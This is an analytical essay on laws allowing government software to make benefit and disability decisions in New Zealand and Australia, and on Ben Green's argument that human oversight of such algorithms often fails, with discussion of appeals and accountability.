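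The regulator also warned that if reviewers agree with a system too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion but a poor test, because even perfect reviewers would agree 99% of the time with a system that was right 99% of the time. An agency could also pass the test by getting its staff to disagree more often, without improving any decisions.

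### New Zealand: any decision, with a standard

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency, a procedure for speeding up legislation. The bill had its first and third readings on 29 May 2026 and became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026). The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, could already automate decisions about certain listed matters, but the bill removes the list, according to the clause-by-clause notes in New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*. The ministry can now approve a computer system to make any decision or exercise any power under the legislation it administers.

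The minister, Louise Upston, argued that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automating these would give case managers more time to help people find work (New Zealand Government (2026)). In its disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development also expects net savings of NZ$158 million over five years from a wider package that includes this law. Only about $20.5 million of that comes from the law itself, through a policy that removes most children from a caregiver's benefit when they turn 18.

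The ministry began using the new arrangements on 1 July, as it announced in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The first benefits it named are for people raising children whose parents cannot care for them. At each annual review, the software continues the payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not reply by the deadline. Carers get at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. The ministry generally cancels the benefit if the carer still has not replied after another eight weeks.

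The ministry's process is much milder than Michigan's system, which treated silence as fraud, and it resembles the one HMRC adopted after its own failure. But the ministry's staff checks protect the budget more than the carer. If someone has reported no change in income or certain costs for three years, a member of staff must consider asking for more information before the payment continues. The ministry describes no similar check before the software suspends payments to someone who has not replied. In Medicare's WISeR programme, by contrast, software can approve a request but a clinician must confirm a refusal. A telephone call before each suspension might reveal that a carer is in hospital and has not opened her post.

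The main safeguard is a standard that the ministry must keep in force. The new law requires the standard to cover accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, among other topics, and the ministry must consult both the Human Rights Commission and the Privacy Commissioner on it. The version of 7 May 2026, in the New Zealand Gazette's earlier *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), gives people who challenge an automated decision a human review. The reviewers must have the power to correct the decision and to consider facts the computer did not. Few of the agencies discussed so far promised as much, and aged-care assessors in Australia have less power than this.

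Other parts of the standard are weaker. Upston said the ministry would automate only decisions that need no discretion, but the standard allows it to automate discretionary decisions once the official responsible for the process has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risks. The ministry told the public broadcaster RNZ that the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). However, the standard's definition of automation includes patterns that machine learning finds in data, so the ministry could still use a risk score.

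Critics mainly object to the breadth of the power. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general authorisation, and a committee that advises on legislation had also warned of its risks. The ministry replied that the safeguards were strong enough. It acknowledged that it had not consulted Māori about the specific proposals, although Māori are overrepresented among people who receive benefits. *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (Menéndez March, 2026) gives the Green Party's objection that a computer cannot tell whether the rules fit a particular situation. This is the problem of dogmatism. The human review could catch it, but only for people who ask for a review.

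### Australia: computers that exercise discretion

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care and equipment for people with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 the government proposed a bill that would let the CEO of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs for a wide range of decisions. These included "evaluative" decisions, which involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that something is true.

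The clearest criticism came from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no other Australian law that expressly let a computer exercise discretion. They contrasted two invented rules. The first depends on whether someone appears in a database of citizens, which a computer can check as well as a person can. The second depends on whether a citizen "would otherwise be at risk of poverty", which requires judgement, and a program has to replace that judgement with fixed categories or patterns from past cases.

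Brennan and colleagues had three more specific objections to the bill as introduced in May. First, the minister could add further kinds of decision to the list by regulation, and to add evaluative decisions needed only to be satisfied that doing so was "appropriate". Second, the bill did not require a human to oversee decisions, although the government's explanatory memorandum described human oversight of the final decision as an appropriate check. Third, only the CEO personally could replace a computer's decision with a better one.

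The last restriction would create a bottleneck. If 5,000 people a year asked for a correction and each request took 20 minutes to read, the CEO would spend about 1,670 hours on them, roughly a working year. The bill did not require the CEO to consider any of them. Brennan and colleagues also worried that the power could affect ordinary reviews, because under existing law the CEO cannot review the CEO's own decisions. But the bill stated that the power to replace decisions left other review rights intact, so the effect was unclear.

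Their concern was partly about a new way to assess people's needs, which closely resembles the aged-care tool. Under the plan announced in 2025, staff would interview each person but could not change the funding that a tool called I-CAN calculated from the answers. They could only request another assessment with different inputs. The agency said this was not an automated system, because trained assessors would carry out the interviews. Brennan and colleagues reply that involving a person makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. The SCHUFA ruling rests on the same principle.

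The government's stated aim was "high quality, efficient and timely services". According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the bill contained protections and provided for standard operating procedures on automation. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that these procedures could restrict computers to the objective parts of a decision, but object that the CEO writes them and Parliament cannot veto them. According to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, the government agreed in July to an amendment requiring the CEO to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days ahead. That is enough time to warn people, but hardly lets anyone test a system.

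People with Disability Australia, in *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), asked Parliament to prohibit all automated decision-making in the scheme. The government did not agree. Its August amendments, which the department lists in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), do not change the automation provisions. They do reflect a clear lesson from Robodebt, because they require the agency to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain any decision to recover the money.

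The bill became law on 20 August 2026. Most of the changes will take effect later, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026). Plans under the new framework begin in April 2027.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent framework in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024 but had published no results or recommendations by the end of May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues. Parliament has instead legislated one statute at a time. By 2024 it had passed 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, often without safeguards. If Parliament had passed a framework first, it could have assessed the disability bill against it.

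### Green's argument against relying on a reviewer

Critics of these laws mostly want human judgement restored, but Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that would solve much less than they hope. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and sorted them by what they require of a human.

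| What the policy asks for | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision based "solely" on automation, or extra rights when there is one | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to overrule the computer in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

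Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed tools look safe, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected, and that it shifts blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the front-line staff who use it. Green concludes that before using a tool, an agency should have to justify it and show that any planned oversight works.

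### Can people do the job?

Green has substantial evidence for the first premise. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase trust in it even when the output is wrong.

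There is also a more general reason to expect human review to fail. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, in which organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those same people to check its work. Judging whether a prediction is wrong can be harder than making one.

This reasoning is most convincing when the reviewer and the machine have the same information. A reviewer who has information the machine lacks has a much easier task. HMRC's experienced staff only had to look for a current job in the PAYE records, not predict emigration better than the travel data did. An official with a letter from Ana's hospital would be in the same position. Green mentions that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors but gives more weight to contrary findings, largely from prediction tasks.

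Better design might also help. Green calls this an open empirical question and cites evidence for having people decide before they see the computer's answer. Green doubts that design can fix everything, partly because oversight policies require both consistency and flexibility without saying which should prevail. That criticism is fair, but legislatures can say which should prevail. Australia's Parliament chose flexibility for job-seeker penalties when it changed "must" to "may", but the agencies then failed to act on the change.

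The first premise therefore holds for many reviews governments rely on, but not for human review in general. Green's conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume a review works until someone has tested it.

Some people would keep a human reviewer even if the test showed that review did not improve outcomes. Susienka argues that a person facing a grave decision deserves someone who appreciates what is at stake, whatever this does for accuracy. Lyons and colleagues likewise describe the ability to contest a decision as a way of upholding dignity and autonomy. Green asks whether oversight improves outcomes, and leaves each agency to define improvement, usually as accuracy or fairness. An agency could count being heard as an improvement too, but being heard is no use to a claimant if the official has no power to act on what they say. The value of a hearing is therefore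 a reason to give reviewers more authority, and agencies still need to check whether reviewers use it.

### False comfort and misplaced blame

The evidence for the second premise is a set of telling examples, but no one has measured how often an oversight requirement persuades a government to adopt a bad tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score because they could overrule it, then upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the score had made no difference to it. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score meant to improve sentences has no use unless it changes some of them.

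Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found statistical disparities in its fraud model but had no immediate concerns about unfairness, partly because a human always made the decision. New Zealand's standard goes further by requiring the ministry to add "substantial human involvement" if it cannot remove or sufficiently reduce the bias in an automated process. The decision then no longer counts as automated. The European hiring and lending experiment suggests that adding a human might achieve little, so an agency with a biased tool should fix it or stop using it.

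Green says much the same about any tool that needs many overrides. This is right about frequent errors, but even a very good rule will cover some cases its writers did not foresee. The eight-week limit in Ana's case might be correct for 999 travellers in 1,000. Abandoning it would be wasteful, and no redesign would anticipate every hospital stay. A power to make rare exceptions is part of using a good rule properly, and does not show that the rule was bad.

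For the third premise, Green describes a Detroit case in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Australia's aged-care department similarly answered complaints about its algorithm by pointing to what assessors had entered.

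Blame does not always fall on the official named on a decision. The Robodebt Royal Commission and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concentrated on departments and the people who ran them. After the unlawful job-seeker cancellations, the Ombudsman traced the fault to policy staff, lawyers and software, not to carelessness by officials who had no way to use their discretion. But those findings came years after the harm, from investigators with special powers, whereas a claimant usually knows only the name at the bottom of the letter.

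Green thinks blame would shift even if oversight worked well, because leaders could defend a harmful policy by pointing to its good quality control. Better reviewers cannot prevent that, but a law can do more by making someone higher up answerable, as the SCHUFA ruling did with the company that calculates a score.

### What Green would require, and what it would cost

In the first of two stages in Green's alternative, called institutional oversight, the agency writes a report justifying the tool. Green would ban some uses however accurate the tool is. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool can largely decide alone where little discretion is needed, as with checking a name in a register. If the decision needs much discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases,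 people decide by default, and the agency adds the tool only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. The agency would test it with members of the public, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after the launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the tool until they approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

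Proof takes time and money, and how much depends on what the agency has to prove. An agency might test whether a new procedure raises the share of planted errors that reviewers catch from 40% to 60%. For a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 95 planted errors under each procedure, or somewhat more if only a few reviewers handle them all. A benefits agency could do this in weeks. Showing that a tool leaves people better off is much harder. Even the Colorado child-protection trial was too small to detect a fairly large change in foster care.

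A strict rule could also keep out a good tool. If the fall in children's injuries in Colorado was real, waiting for certainty would mean more injured children each year. Coglianese and Lai would add that nobody demands such evidence from the existing human process. These are good reasons to require more evidence when the stakes are higher, and Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses. They are weaker reasons for skipping the test, because an agency can introduce a tool gradually and compare results with and without it. The Colorado county did this with its randomised trial, which protected it from committing to a tool that did not work.

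Democratic approval may be the weaker stage. New Zealand's Parliament approved a general power to automate benefit decisions in a single day, before most of the systems that will use it existed. Dutch legislators voted down a hardship clause after being warned that the system needed one. Green wants approval for each tool, based on a published report, which would give legislators something specific to examine if they had the time and inclination to read it.

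### Does an appeal escape the problem?

Governments that automate a decision usually offer human review afterwards. Green objects that people have to ask for help after they have been harmed, that many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and that reviewers are bad at judging algorithms anyway.

The last objection is the least persuasive. An appeal reviewer often has evidence from the claimant that the computer lacked, and can take time over a single case. Many Michigan claimants who appealed got their fraud findings overturned. A good appeal also requires that the reviewer be free to change the original result. New Zealand's standard gives reviewers that freedom, but Australia's aged-care rules apparently do not.

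The shortage of appeals is a much more serious problem than reviewers' mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases. The agency corrects 80 decisions and leaves 920 wrong. Perfect reviewers would correct only 20 more, whereas doubling the number of appeals would correct another 80. An agency that focuses on training reviewers may therefore be working on the smaller problem.

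Response rates vary, but they can be low even when people are invited to come forward. Only about a quarter of the cancelled food cards in Telangana led to an application after the Supreme Court's order. When Australia's employment department asked 361 former job seekers for information that might bring them compensation, 54 replied. Lyons and colleagues list common obstacles, including agencies that never notify people of a decision, explain it badly or do not say how to appeal. Going to court also costs money, takes time and requires people to know their rights.

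Agencies can remove some of these obstacles. Lyons and colleagues discuss a proposal called "contestability by design", in which people likely to be affected help design the system, and explanations and a way to object are built into it. An agency can also let people correct the facts before it acts, and keep paying them during a dispute. Michigan agreed to delay collection during appeals, and the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended the same for disputed debts. Continuing payments until someone has spoken to the claimant also protects people who would never object.

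Appeals also correct one case at a time, which is why they did not stop Robodebt. If an agency had to look for similar cases after each successful appeal, it could help people who had not appealed. In the example above, if the 80 successful appeals revealed a fault that had also affected half of the other 920 people, the agency could correct another 460 decisions.
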